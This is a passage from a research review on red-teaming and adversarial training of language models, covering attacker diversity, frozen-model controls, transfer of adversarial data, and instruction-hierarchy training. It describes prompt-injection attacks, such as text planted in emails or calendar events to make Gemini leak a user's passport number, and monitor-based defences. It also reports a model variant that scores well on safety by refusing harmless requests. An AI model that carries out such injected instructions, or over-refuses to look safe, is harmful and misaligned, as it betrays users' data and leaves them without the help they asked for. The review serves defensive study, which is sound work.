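Tiredness may make attackers repeat themselves more, although the evidence is indirect. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to draw out a chatbot's prejudice against graduates of universities like their own. The work caused stress, though participants also felt that they were protecting others. Ganguli and colleagues' workers mostly enjoyed their task, so strain seems to depend on the topic and the people. Neither result shows that strained attackers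 repeat themselves more.

### Models learn the habits of particular people

Retraining can also make a model better at handling the particular people who attacked it. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues noticed that their model did well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test entries, but its performance "dropped substantially" on entries by annotators whose work they had left out of training. From then on, they took about half of each test set from such annotators.

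Nie and colleagues planned for this problem by reserving some writers for the test set. The gap appeared as the model trained on more of the other writers' work. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy.

| Training data | All test examples | Examples by test-only writers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference data | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Also fact-checking data | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Also round 1 | 35.8% | 36.8% |
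| Also round 2 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Also round 3 | 53.7% | 49.7% |

At first, the test-only writers' examples were no harder than the rest. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored four percentage points lower on them than on the full test set. BERT and XLNet had gaps of 5.1 and 3.1 points after the same training. The full test set includes the test-only writers' examples, so the gap between new and familiar writers must be larger.

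Training on the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 20.9 points on all test examples and by 16.0 points on examples from writers who contributed only to the test set. About three quarters of the improvement therefore carried over to new people, which is a good result for the method. However, a fooling rate measured with the same attackers in every round will make the model look more reliable than it would be against new ones.

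### Automated attackers that lose variety

Repetition is easier to study when the attacker is a model, because researchers can record every attempt and run the whole process again. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another over 12 rounds, and ran this process three times. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A third model judged the attacks, and the attacker earned a reward only for those that succeeded. Tava then trained the defender to refuse up to 64 successful attacks and to keep answering up to 32 harmless requests.

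Tava measured variety using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Variety was the average distance between the lists for attacks on the same request. By round 12, it had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's level in the three runs. Tava also gave the attackers one try at each of 26 test requests against a frozen copy of the original defender. Over the same period, their success rate rose from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%.

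In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. Part of the fall came from the attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduces the loss of variety to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing results from late in training, so the exact figures may somewhat favor the hypothesis.

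In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of the drop in variety. One possibility was that retraining the defender blocked so many attacks that only a few kinds still worked. To test this, Tava trained one attacker against a defender that kept changing and another against a frozen one, and measured variety after each of 24 attacker updates, two per round.

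| Variety compared with the untrained attacker | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender retrained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |

The attacker facing the frozen defender lost variety sooner, and both attackers ended with similar variety. Retraining the defender therefore appears to have delayed the loss rather than caused it, although there was only one run of each kind. The reward for success is a more likely cause, since an attacker that learns only from success will move towards whatever already works. From the beginning, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in the full set did, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others.

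People who earn a bonus for each success have a similar incentive. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators used templates partly to raise the model's error rate, even though they were paid by the hour. But people can also get bored, swap ideas and draw on different backgrounds, and neither of Tava's experiments included human attackers. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), the most capable automated attackers perform about as well as experienced people, but that doesn't mean their attacks are as varied.

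Wallace and colleagues' experiment provides a little direct evidence about people. People who faced a frozen model wrote statements that were more alike than those written by people who faced a retrained one (average similarity 41.9 against 39.5 out of 100). The difference is small, but consistent with Tava's finding that variety fell sooner against a frozen defender.

A high fooling rate can be misleading if the attacks have become less varied. The rate may rise while attackers explore less and less of the model's failures, then fall sharply once developers fix the failures that the attackers' one style of attack exploits.

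### Attacking an unchanged model for comparison

The most direct remedy is a frozen-model control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people fool a model on 30% of attempts in the first round. The developers keep a frozen copy and retrain the original for several rounds, while similar groups of people attack each. By the last round, attackers fool the frozen copy on 40% of attempts and the retrained model on 25%. Looking only at the retrained model, its improvement seems to be 5 percentage points. But the attackers would now fool an unrepaired model 10 points more often than before, so the improvement due to retraining is

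$$(30\%-25\%) + (40\%-30\%) = 15\text{ points}.$$

Both models started out identical, so the starting rate cancels and the estimate is the gap between their rates in the last round. Retraining has halved the attackers' odds of success, from two successes for every three failures to one for every three. With 200 attempts on each model, random variation alone gives the gap a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points, and the interval would be wider if a few people made most of the attempts.

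The calculation assumes that the two groups of attackers are equally skilled, and that their skill works equally well on either model. The second part fails if attackers specialise. To allow for this, one can add a term $\theta_{im}$ to the equation for how much better attacker $i$ does against model $m$ than general skill would predict. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) uses a term of this kind for pairs of baseball teams. The frozen-model comparison, measured in log odds, then gives

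$$(r_{\text{retrained}}-r_{\text{frozen}}) + (\bar\theta_{\text{frozen}}-\bar\theta_{\text{retrained}}),$$

where the bars are averages over the attackers of each model. The first bracket is the real gain in resistance, and the second is the difference in specialisation.

People who spend weeks on a frozen model can collect weaknesses that they can keep exploiting because nobody repairs them, while people who attack the retrained model lose some of theirs after every round. The second bracket is then positive, and the comparison overstates how much harder the retrained model is to attack for someone who has specialised in neither. A more complicated statistical model won't necessarily solve this. If it has a separate term for every pair, it has more unknowns than the results can determine, as the baseball paper points out.

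Tava's second study suggests that the bias can also go the other way. In the last few updates, both attackers had similar success against the defenders they were training on: 57% to 65% against the changing defender and 51% to 67% against the frozen one. But the attacker trained against the changing defender had apparently become stronger. On a separate set of requests, it succeeded on 84% of attempts against the original defender, compared with 67% for the other attacker. This would have hidden some of the changing defender's improvement, making it look as if 12 rounds of retraining had achieved almost nothing. With only one run of each kind, chance may explain part of the difference between the attackers.

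### Ways to assign and compare attackers

Random assignment makes groups of attackers equally skilled on average at the start, but it can't stop people from learning different things afterward. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to chatbots at random and did not tell them which one they were talking to. Dziemian and colleagues gave every participant a different set of made-up names for the models, so that reputation would not affect which ones people chose. However, participants could switch between models and adapt an attack that had worked on one to another.

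Researchers can reduce that problem by recruiting new attackers in each round and dividing them at random between the frozen and retrained models. The new attackers have not had time to specialise, and the retrained model has not been trained on their writing. Researchers can also check whether the new groups are equally skilled by comparing their success rates against the frozen model, which should stay about the same from round to round if they are.

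But newcomers may miss failures that experienced attackers would find, so it is useful to have both. Continuing the example, suppose newcomers fool the frozen model on 30% of attempts and the retrained one on 21%. Their gap is 9 points, compared with 15 for the experienced attackers. The extra 6 points may reflect experienced attackers' knowledge of the frozen model's weaknesses. This part of the gap still matters to a developer who faces persistent attackers, because regular repairs make that knowledge outdated.

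When random assignment is impossible or the groups turn out uneven, researchers can estimate each attacker's skill. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for every worker, along with terms for the chatbot, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan and the website the worker came from. Their main comparisons between chatbots still held. This method works best when many attackers have faced more than one model, because their results show how the same person does against different models. But a fixed baseline treats skill as constant. If everyone gains experience while the developers improve the model, more data of the same kind won't separate the two effects, and researchers will need a frozen model or new attackers to do so.

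Researchers can also measure how many attempts or minutes each attacker takes to find a first failure. This is one measure of discovery effort, and it keeps someone who reuses one trick 50 times from counting as 50 successes. But some people never succeed, and researchers know only that those people would have needed more tries than they made. A simple average of the tries people made therefore depends on how many they were allowed. If each try has a 20% chance of success, people make 3.4 tries on average when the limit is five and 4.5 when the limit is ten, even though the model is equally easy to fool. Nie and colleagues raised their limit from five to ten after round 1.

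Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids the problem. For each try $k$, researchers divide the number of people who first succeed on that try by the number who were still trying. Calling this fraction $h_k$, the estimated share of attackers who need more than $k$ tries is

$$S(k) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k).$$

Two rounds with limits of five and ten tries can then be compared fairly over the first five. The method assumes that people who stop without success would have done about as well on their next try as those who carry on. A fixed limit satisfies this assumption because it stops everyone at the same point. People who give up early may violate it, since they have often run out of ideas. In that case, the method makes the model look easier to break than it is.

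## Whether training on adversarial examples helps with other kinds of input

Retraining makes a model more reliable in ordinary use only if the model also improves on inputs unlike those that attackers write. Two controlled experiments from 2021 compared adversarial data with ordinary data, which people write without trying to fool a model, and the results seemed to conflict. In the first, models trained on one round of adversarial data usually did worse on outside tests than models trained on ordinary data. In the second, models trained on adversarial data did better after 20 rounds.

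### One round of adversarial questions

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third had no model to fool. Writers in all three groups wrote five questions about each passage, and the passages came from the same pool of 10,000 openings of Wikipedia articles. Base pay was the same for everyone, but writers in the first two groups could double it by fooling the model every time.

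The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If three of a writer's five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into one set. Three questions drawn at random from the same five went into another set, whether or not they had fooled BERT. A third set received three questions about that passage from the group without a model.

The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered exactly right after training on each set. The scores are averages over three adversarial test sets from an earlier study and 12 outside datasets, which other researchers built from sources such as news articles, school exams and biomedical texts. The "starting data" is the 23,100 existing questions that the researchers used to train the models under attack.

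| Training questions | RoBERTa, adversarial tests | RoBERTa, outside tests | BERT, adversarial tests | BERT, outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Random draw from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| Starting data only | 26.7 | 46.6 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| Starting data and fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
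| Starting data and random draw | 37.0 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Starting data and ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 | 19.1 | 35.4 |

RoBERTa did much better on other adversarial questions after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones, but it did worse on the outside datasets. BERT also did significantly better on 9 of the 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions. The main exception was DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1 after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary ones. The people who wrote DROP's questions were also asked to beat a model, so DROP is another adversarial test.

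The random draw separates two possible causes of the poor results on outside data. If trying to fool a model led people to write less useful questions, training on the random draw should work about as badly as training on the questions that fooled BERT. If the problem was keeping only the successes, it should work about as well as training on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 1.3 points lower on the outside datasets when trained on the random draw than when trained on ordinary questions, and a further 4.6 points lower when trained on the successes. For BERT, the gaps were 3.0 and 6.7 points. Most of the harm therefore came from throwing away unsuccessful attempts. Doing so didn't help on the adversarial tests either, where training on the random draw gave slightly better results than training on the successes.

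One likely reason is that a collection of failures leaves out what the model already does well. In samples of 1,130 questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so a training set made only of its failures would contain few questions about them. Mistakes by the writers may have added to the harm, because Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

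Developers normally add failures to data they already have, as in the lower half of the table. Doing this raised BERT's average on the outside datasets but lowered RoBERTa's from 46.6 to 42.2. The drop doesn't seem to be general, because adding questions that had fooled ELECTRA raised RoBERTa's average to 48.3. In both cases, though, adding the same number of ordinary questions worked better.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

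Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round was too short a test. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books. Each of three separate groups, with about 100 to 120 workers per group, wrote 11,000 statements. The first group worked without a model, the second worked against a frozen model, and the third worked against one that the researchers retrained after every round. After other workers checked the labels, 7,684, 7,102 and 6,911 statements remained, respectively.

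The fooling rate fell over the rounds for the retrained model and stayed roughly flat for the frozen one. Because the groups worked in parallel, at the same times of day, this is among the best evidence that retraining itself makes a model harder to fool.

To test whether the benefit extended to statements that nobody had written to fool a model, the researchers asked experts to write 1,000 challenging statements about the same ten passages, and dropped 21 that crowdworkers found too unclear. They then trained RoBERTa on the statements each group had written by the end of each round. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy over the first four rounds, but its benefit soon levelled off, while adversarial data kept improving accuracy and overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the group that faced the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary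 statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for ordinary data. Data from the group that faced the frozen model gave an accuracy between the two, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

People scored 93.2% on the same test. The best model made more than twice as many errors, despite training on about 700 statements per passage.

ALBERT, a newer model that the writers had never tried to fool, also benefited. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the frozen-model group and 85.8% with data from the retrained-model group. Giving writers a model to fool therefore added 1.5 points, and retraining that model between rounds added another 1.2.

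Greater variety probably explains part of the advantage. In samples of equal size, people who faced the retrained model used 25,600 different pairs of adjacent words, compared with 23,300 for people without a model. Their sentences were also longer and became more complex over the rounds. Their statements contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model given only the statements, without the passages, predicted the label correctly for 69.7% of theirs, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary statements.

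Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that they were still better value because ordinary data had stopped helping much. But for the same money, the researchers could have collected about 40 rounds of ordinary data, and they collected only 20.

Twenty rounds made the model much better at judging new statements about ten passages, but not measurably better at judging statements about other texts. On two outside test sets, the final models all scored about the same as the model from before the first round, whichever of the three kinds of data they were trained on.

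### How both results can be right

The experiments differed in several ways that affect how useful adversarial data looks.

| | Kaushik and colleagues (questions written against BERT) | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Passages used in training | 3,412 | 10 |
| Training examples per passage | about 3 | about 700 |
| Attempts kept | successes only, or a random draw | all that passed checking |
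| Share of examples that other workers checked | about 20% | 100% |
| Main test | datasets from other sources | new statements about the same passages |

The most obvious difference is the number of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues' single round corresponds to the early part of the longer experiment, when ordinary data also gave better results. But the group that faced the frozen model was in effect doing one very long round, and its data still gave better results than ordinary data eventually. So adversarial data can be better even without retraining between rounds, if there is enough of it for each passage. With only ten passages, people with no model to fool may also run out of new things to write, which would make ordinary data level off sooner than it would with thousands of passages.

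Which attempts are kept also matters. Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed checking, including those that hadn't fooled the model. The closest match in the other experiment is the random draw, which was only slightly worse than ordinary data for RoBERTa.

In the longer experiment, adversarial data helped only on passages that the model had trained on, and neither experiment found it generally better for unfamiliar texts. It seems to help if the test passages share a source with the training passages. One of the 12 outside datasets came from the same collection as Kaushik and colleagues' passages, and on it RoBERTa did about as well with the random draw (48.1) as with ordinary questions (47.9).

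### What more rounds can achieve in theory

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version of the cycle. In each round, a learner produces a model with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the data collected so far. Attackers then reveal all of that model's failures, and the next round's data is an equal mixture of the original data and the failures from every earlier round.

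Suppose the original data matches the inputs that matter, and call the models $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first fails on at most a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Its failures make up half of the data for $h_1$, so $h_1$ can get at most a share $2\epsilon$ of them wrong without exceeding its overall error limit. The share of inputs on which both models fail is therefore at most

$$\epsilon \times 2\epsilon = 2\epsilon^2.$$

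By the same reasoning, $h_0$ and $h_2$ both fail on at most $3\epsilon^2$ of inputs, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ both fail on at most $6\epsilon^2$. If the three models vote, the majority is wrong only where at least two of them fail, which is at most $11\epsilon^2$ of inputs. With an error rate of 1% in each round, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of inputs.

More rounds don't give a stronger guarantee. After 20 rounds, each round's failures make up 1/21 of the data, so a model can get 21% of an early round's failures wrong and still have an overall error rate of 1%. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems, no number of extra rounds reduces the error below the order of $\epsilon^2$. They also found such a limit in simulations on two popular datasets.

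Wrong labels make the problem worse because they account for a growing share of the collected "failures", as Nie and colleagues found when they checked their own examples.

These results concern the worst case, so they are consistent with the 20-round experiment, in which accuracy kept rising well after the third round, but they show that this improvement was not guaranteed. The theory assumes a vote among successive models, whereas developers usually deploy only the latest one.

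### Training one model on another's failures

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) tested whether failures are specific to one model, which would mean developers had to collect new ones for every model they built. People wrote questions to fool three models of increasing strength. They succeeded on 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, an older and much weaker model, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. The researchers kept 10,000 successful questions from each of the three sets for training.

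The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each collection, or on 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset. Natural Questions is another ordinary dataset. F1 here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| RoBERTa trained on | SQuAD | Natural Questions | New questions that beat BiDAF | New questions that beat BERT | New questions that beat RoBERTa |
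|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF's failures | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT's failures | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa's failures | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On questions that had beaten RoBERTa, training on BiDAF's failures helped almost as much as training on RoBERTa's own. Old failures therefore stay useful when developers move to a stronger model. They may be the better choice if the model also has to handle ordinary questions, since scores on both ordinary datasets were lower when the training questions had been written to beat a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that people have to move further from ordinary questions to beat a stronger model. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 of 100 sampled SQuAD questions, but for only 8 of 100 questions that beat BiDAF.

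The drop on SQuAD disappeared when the researchers trained on all of SQuAD, about 87,600 questions, together with the adversarial ones. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD when trained without the adversarial questions and between 86.5 and 86.7 when trained with them. On the questions it had previously answered wrongly, its score rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. Kaushik and colleagues also found little drop on the kind of data their models had started with. The drop they found for RoBERTa was on datasets from other sources, so a stable score on a developer's usual test can hide a drop on other inputs.

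As with Nie and colleagues' ensemble, some failures depended only on the random numbers used in training. The RoBERTa model that people attacked scored 5.9 rather than zero on the questions it had failed, because partly correct answers earned some credit. New copies trained on the same data averaged 26.7 on those questions, so improvements from adversarial data should be measured from 26.7, not 5.9.

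BiDAF didn't learn from its failures. After training on questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. More rounds of attack and retraining probably wouldn't have helped such a weak model much.

### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2021 experiments with people attacking a current large language model. The closest comparison is between kinds of existing training examples. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 ordinary examples of natural language inference. They then replaced up to 500 examples for each of the three possible answers with examples of a particular kind, and tested the resulting models on outside datasets.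 The hard datasets included Nie and colleagues' adversarial ones.

| Training data for GPT-4o-mini | Hard outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary examples | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Some replaced with examples the model got wrong | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Some replaced with examples the model was unsure about | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Some replaced with simple machine-written examples | 58.8% | 83.3% |
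| Some replaced with complex machine-written examples | 60.9% | 82.2% |

Training on examples that the model got wrong didn't help, probably because many were mislabeled. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and found that 54% seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 24% of the examples the model was unsure about and 4% of ordinary ones. These were existing examples, not ones written to fool a model, but adversarial collection has a similar problem. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) report that large language models are harder to beat, and that writers sometimes resort to questions that are ambiguous or confusing even to people.

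The first row of the table shows another change since 2021. BERT and RoBERTa needed training to do these tasks at all, but GPT-4o-mini could already do this one. Every kind of training in the table made it worse on the hard outside tests. Comparing adversarial with ordinary data is no longer enough for models like this, because training on either may be worse than no training.

Failures seem more useful for training when the answers are easy to verify. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on school mathematics. The model tries each problem several times and learns from the contrast between its right and wrong attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth. The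 advantage over a random tenth was only 1 to 5 points. The evidence that the benefit extends to other problems is weak. Given eight tries at each of 15 questions on a harder outside test, the model trained on hard problems solved six, and the original model solved five.

Studies also disagree about whether learning from difficult examples helps with easy ones, or the reverse. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy examples produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard tests that training on hard examples did. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues found much less transfer. They used the Rasch model and results from thousands of language models to sort questions into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on one level at a time. The benefit was greatest at neighbouring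 levels and shrank with distance, and sometimes models did worse than without training. They suggest that earlier studies conflict partly because many relied on human judgements of difficulty, which are a poor guide to what is hard for models. Their measure is closer to how adversarial collection selects examples, so their result is a reason to keep easier examples in the training data.

Some recent work with automated attackers suggests that repeated rounds of training can have wider benefits. In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker model altered images to mislead models that answer questions about them. Training on the altered images generally worked better than training on clean ones. The benefit tended to grow with each round and extended to models from other families. The attacker started with examples of adding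 an object to an image, but went on to find several other kinds of alteration.

Variety in the training examples may matter as much for text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of adversarial training partly to small, fixed datasets that can't cover the diversity of language, so a simple rewording or translation can still defeat a safety-trained model.

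## Whether safety training holds against new attacks on language models

OpenAI researchers generated new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the model, to keep a chatbot from overfitting to a fixed set of attacks. The retrained model resisted human attackers much better than the original. However, an automated attacker that kept learning succeeded more and more often, and other studies have found smaller gains against attacks unlike those in training.

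### Training a model to rank its instructions

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to prioritize instructions by authority, from the company that provides the model (the "system" level) at the top to text from tools at the bottom. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a model to tutor students in math without giving away answers. If a student asks for just the answer to an equation, the model should offer a hint instead.

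The rule has an exact form. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting down from the highest. The set of acceptable responses after each level is

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response is in both sets,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

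A lower-ranking instruction therefore applies only if the model can obey it without breaking a higher-ranking one. The model can't both withhold the answer and give it, so the student's demand for the answer doesn't apply. A request for a hint in Spanish would still apply.

Teaching this rule by rewarding good responses can go wrong in several ways. A model may fail because the task is too hard, rather than because it obeyed the wrong instruction. If a second model judges the responses, its mistakes distort the rewards. And a model can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or always answering in a certain format. Some tasks combined up to six such rules, and others asked the model to extract information from a message and report it in a strict format. Others were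 harmless requests worded to look forbidden, which the model failed if it refused.

The attacker was a frozen model without safeguards. For each task, it had a limited number of tries to write a message that would make the current version of GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking instruction. The researchers then trained GPT-5-Mini on the final message, rewarding responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R.

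GPT-5-Mini-R did better than the original against three sets of attacks that the researchers had kept out of training: attacks using one particular strategy, attacks from a different attacker model, and a stored collection of attacks by people. It also did better than the original on most tests with other kinds of tasks. The table gives the share of cases each model handled correctly.

| Fixed test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
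|---|---|---|
| Conversations where user and system conflict | 84% | 95% |
| Conversations where user and developer conflict | 83% | 95% |
| Conversations where developer and system conflict | 86% | 86% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |

Across 16 tests, including one with human attackers, the average rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but the gains were uneven. The two security tests in the last rows both include prompt injection, yet the improvement was 3 points on one and 56 on the other, so how successful the training appears depends largely on the choice of test.

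### People attacking the retrained model

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack three systems: the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with an output monitor. The same model served as the monitor and checked each response for violations. An attack failed if the monitor found one. Workers could refine their attacks as they went.

| System | Tasks | Attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
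|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The original model served as an unretrained control, because people attacked it in the same exercise and for the same pay. Retraining cut the share of tasks that people broke by about two thirds, even though they made more attempts per task. As a rough measure of the effort needed to find a failure, people made about 90 attempts for each task they broke on the original model and about 450 on the retrained one. The reported success rates per attempt imply a somewhat smaller increase, about fourfold, perhaps because the researchers averaged them task by task.

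The monitor's effect is less certain. Success per task was 4.6 percentage points lower with the monitor on, but the 95% interval for this reduction runs from just below zero to about 9.5 points. Workers also made fewer attempts per task with the monitor on, which by itself would have lowered their success somewhat.

The pay scheme discouraged workers from sharing attacks and from giving up on difficult targets, both of which can distort a fooling rate. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. On top of base pay, the researchers funded a bounty for each combination at $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 for 17 workers, and split it among those who succeeded. Anyone who shared a working attack would therefore reduce their own payment, and people who succeeded against difficult targets would get more because fewer would split the bounty. At the success rates in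 the table, about six people would split the bounty for the original model and get $85 each, while two would split the one for the retrained model and get $255 each.

This is strong evidence that training on machine-written attacks can protect a model against people who adapt their attacks. However, the workers tried their new attacks only on the kinds of tasks used in training.

### Resistance gained by refusing

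Guo and colleagues trained another version of the model without the harmless requests to see what those requests contributed. Higher scores are better in every column of the table, and 1 is perfect.

| Training tasks | Resisting attacks | Answering harmless requests that look forbidden | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without harmless requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

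The version trained without harmless requests resisted attacks slightly better but refused far more harmless requests. A developer who tested only for attacks would have chosen this much less helpful version.

The full training also had some drawbacks. GPT-5-Mini-R did about as well as the original on science and math questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. A score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

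### Attackers that keep learning

Guo and colleagues then froze GPT-5-Mini-R and trained an attacker model against it. They rewarded the attacker, a version of GPT-5 without its safeguards, each time it made GPT-5-Mini-R break a rule. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate kept rising. The output monitor slowed the attacker's progress considerably, although it had added little protection against fixed sets of attacks.

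This is consistent with the results from human attackers. Retraining had made failures harder to find, but enough remained for a persistent attacker to learn where they were. The attacker had an advantage it might not have in practice, since nobody repaired the model while the attacker was learning.

A fixed set of attacks can miss these remaining failures, as HateCheck did for hate speech, because it covers only known weaknesses. A fixed test also usually gives the average success of its attacks, but a real attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

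$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%,$$

and one who learns from failed attempts will do better. Finally, a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. GPT-5-Mini-R reached 100% on OpenAI's internal injection test, and in July 2026 Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's latest models had reached the ceiling on commonly used robustness tests.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how misleading a fixed test can be. Google used automated attacks to train Gemini 2.5, pairing each successful attack with a response that ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked. Google then had automated attackers search for new attacks on Gemini 2.5 and compared the results with those for an undefended Gemini 2.0.

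In the test, an attacker planted text in an email or a calendar event to make the model give away the user's passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often each method's best attack worked in conversations the attacker had not seen. TAP and Actor-Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search uses random text.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
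|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After the retraining, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but the strongest method still worked nearly every time with the calendar tool. That method needed 2,160 queries per tool to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed on Gemini 2.0. An attacker who could choose among the methods would have succeeded with the calendar tool almost as often as before the retraining.

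When the researchers instead replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Those prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data, so the improvement extended to new tools. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests. The replay and adaptive results differ partly because the replay averaged over many attacks, while the adaptive tests took the best one.

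The comparison between the two Gemini models doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues think the greater capability probably made attacks in ordinary language more effective, which hid some of the benefit of retraining. They also used the same attack methods in training and testing, and say they cannot measure the protection against unknown methods.

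Adding a warning to the model's input not to reveal private information improved results in the calendar test. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the retrained Gemini 2.5. But such a warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and it may work less well against more complicated attacks.

Repairs outside the model can also leave many failures. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran repeated rounds of attack and repair without retraining any model. After these rounds, their system had fixed 90% of the software flaws tested, but a chatbot filter whose rules it rewrote blocked only 45% of jailbreaks.

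Fixed tests are still common. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports gains on fixed tests but says it is unknown whether the gains would hold against attacks adapted to the retrained models. It cites five earlier studies that also used fixed tests.

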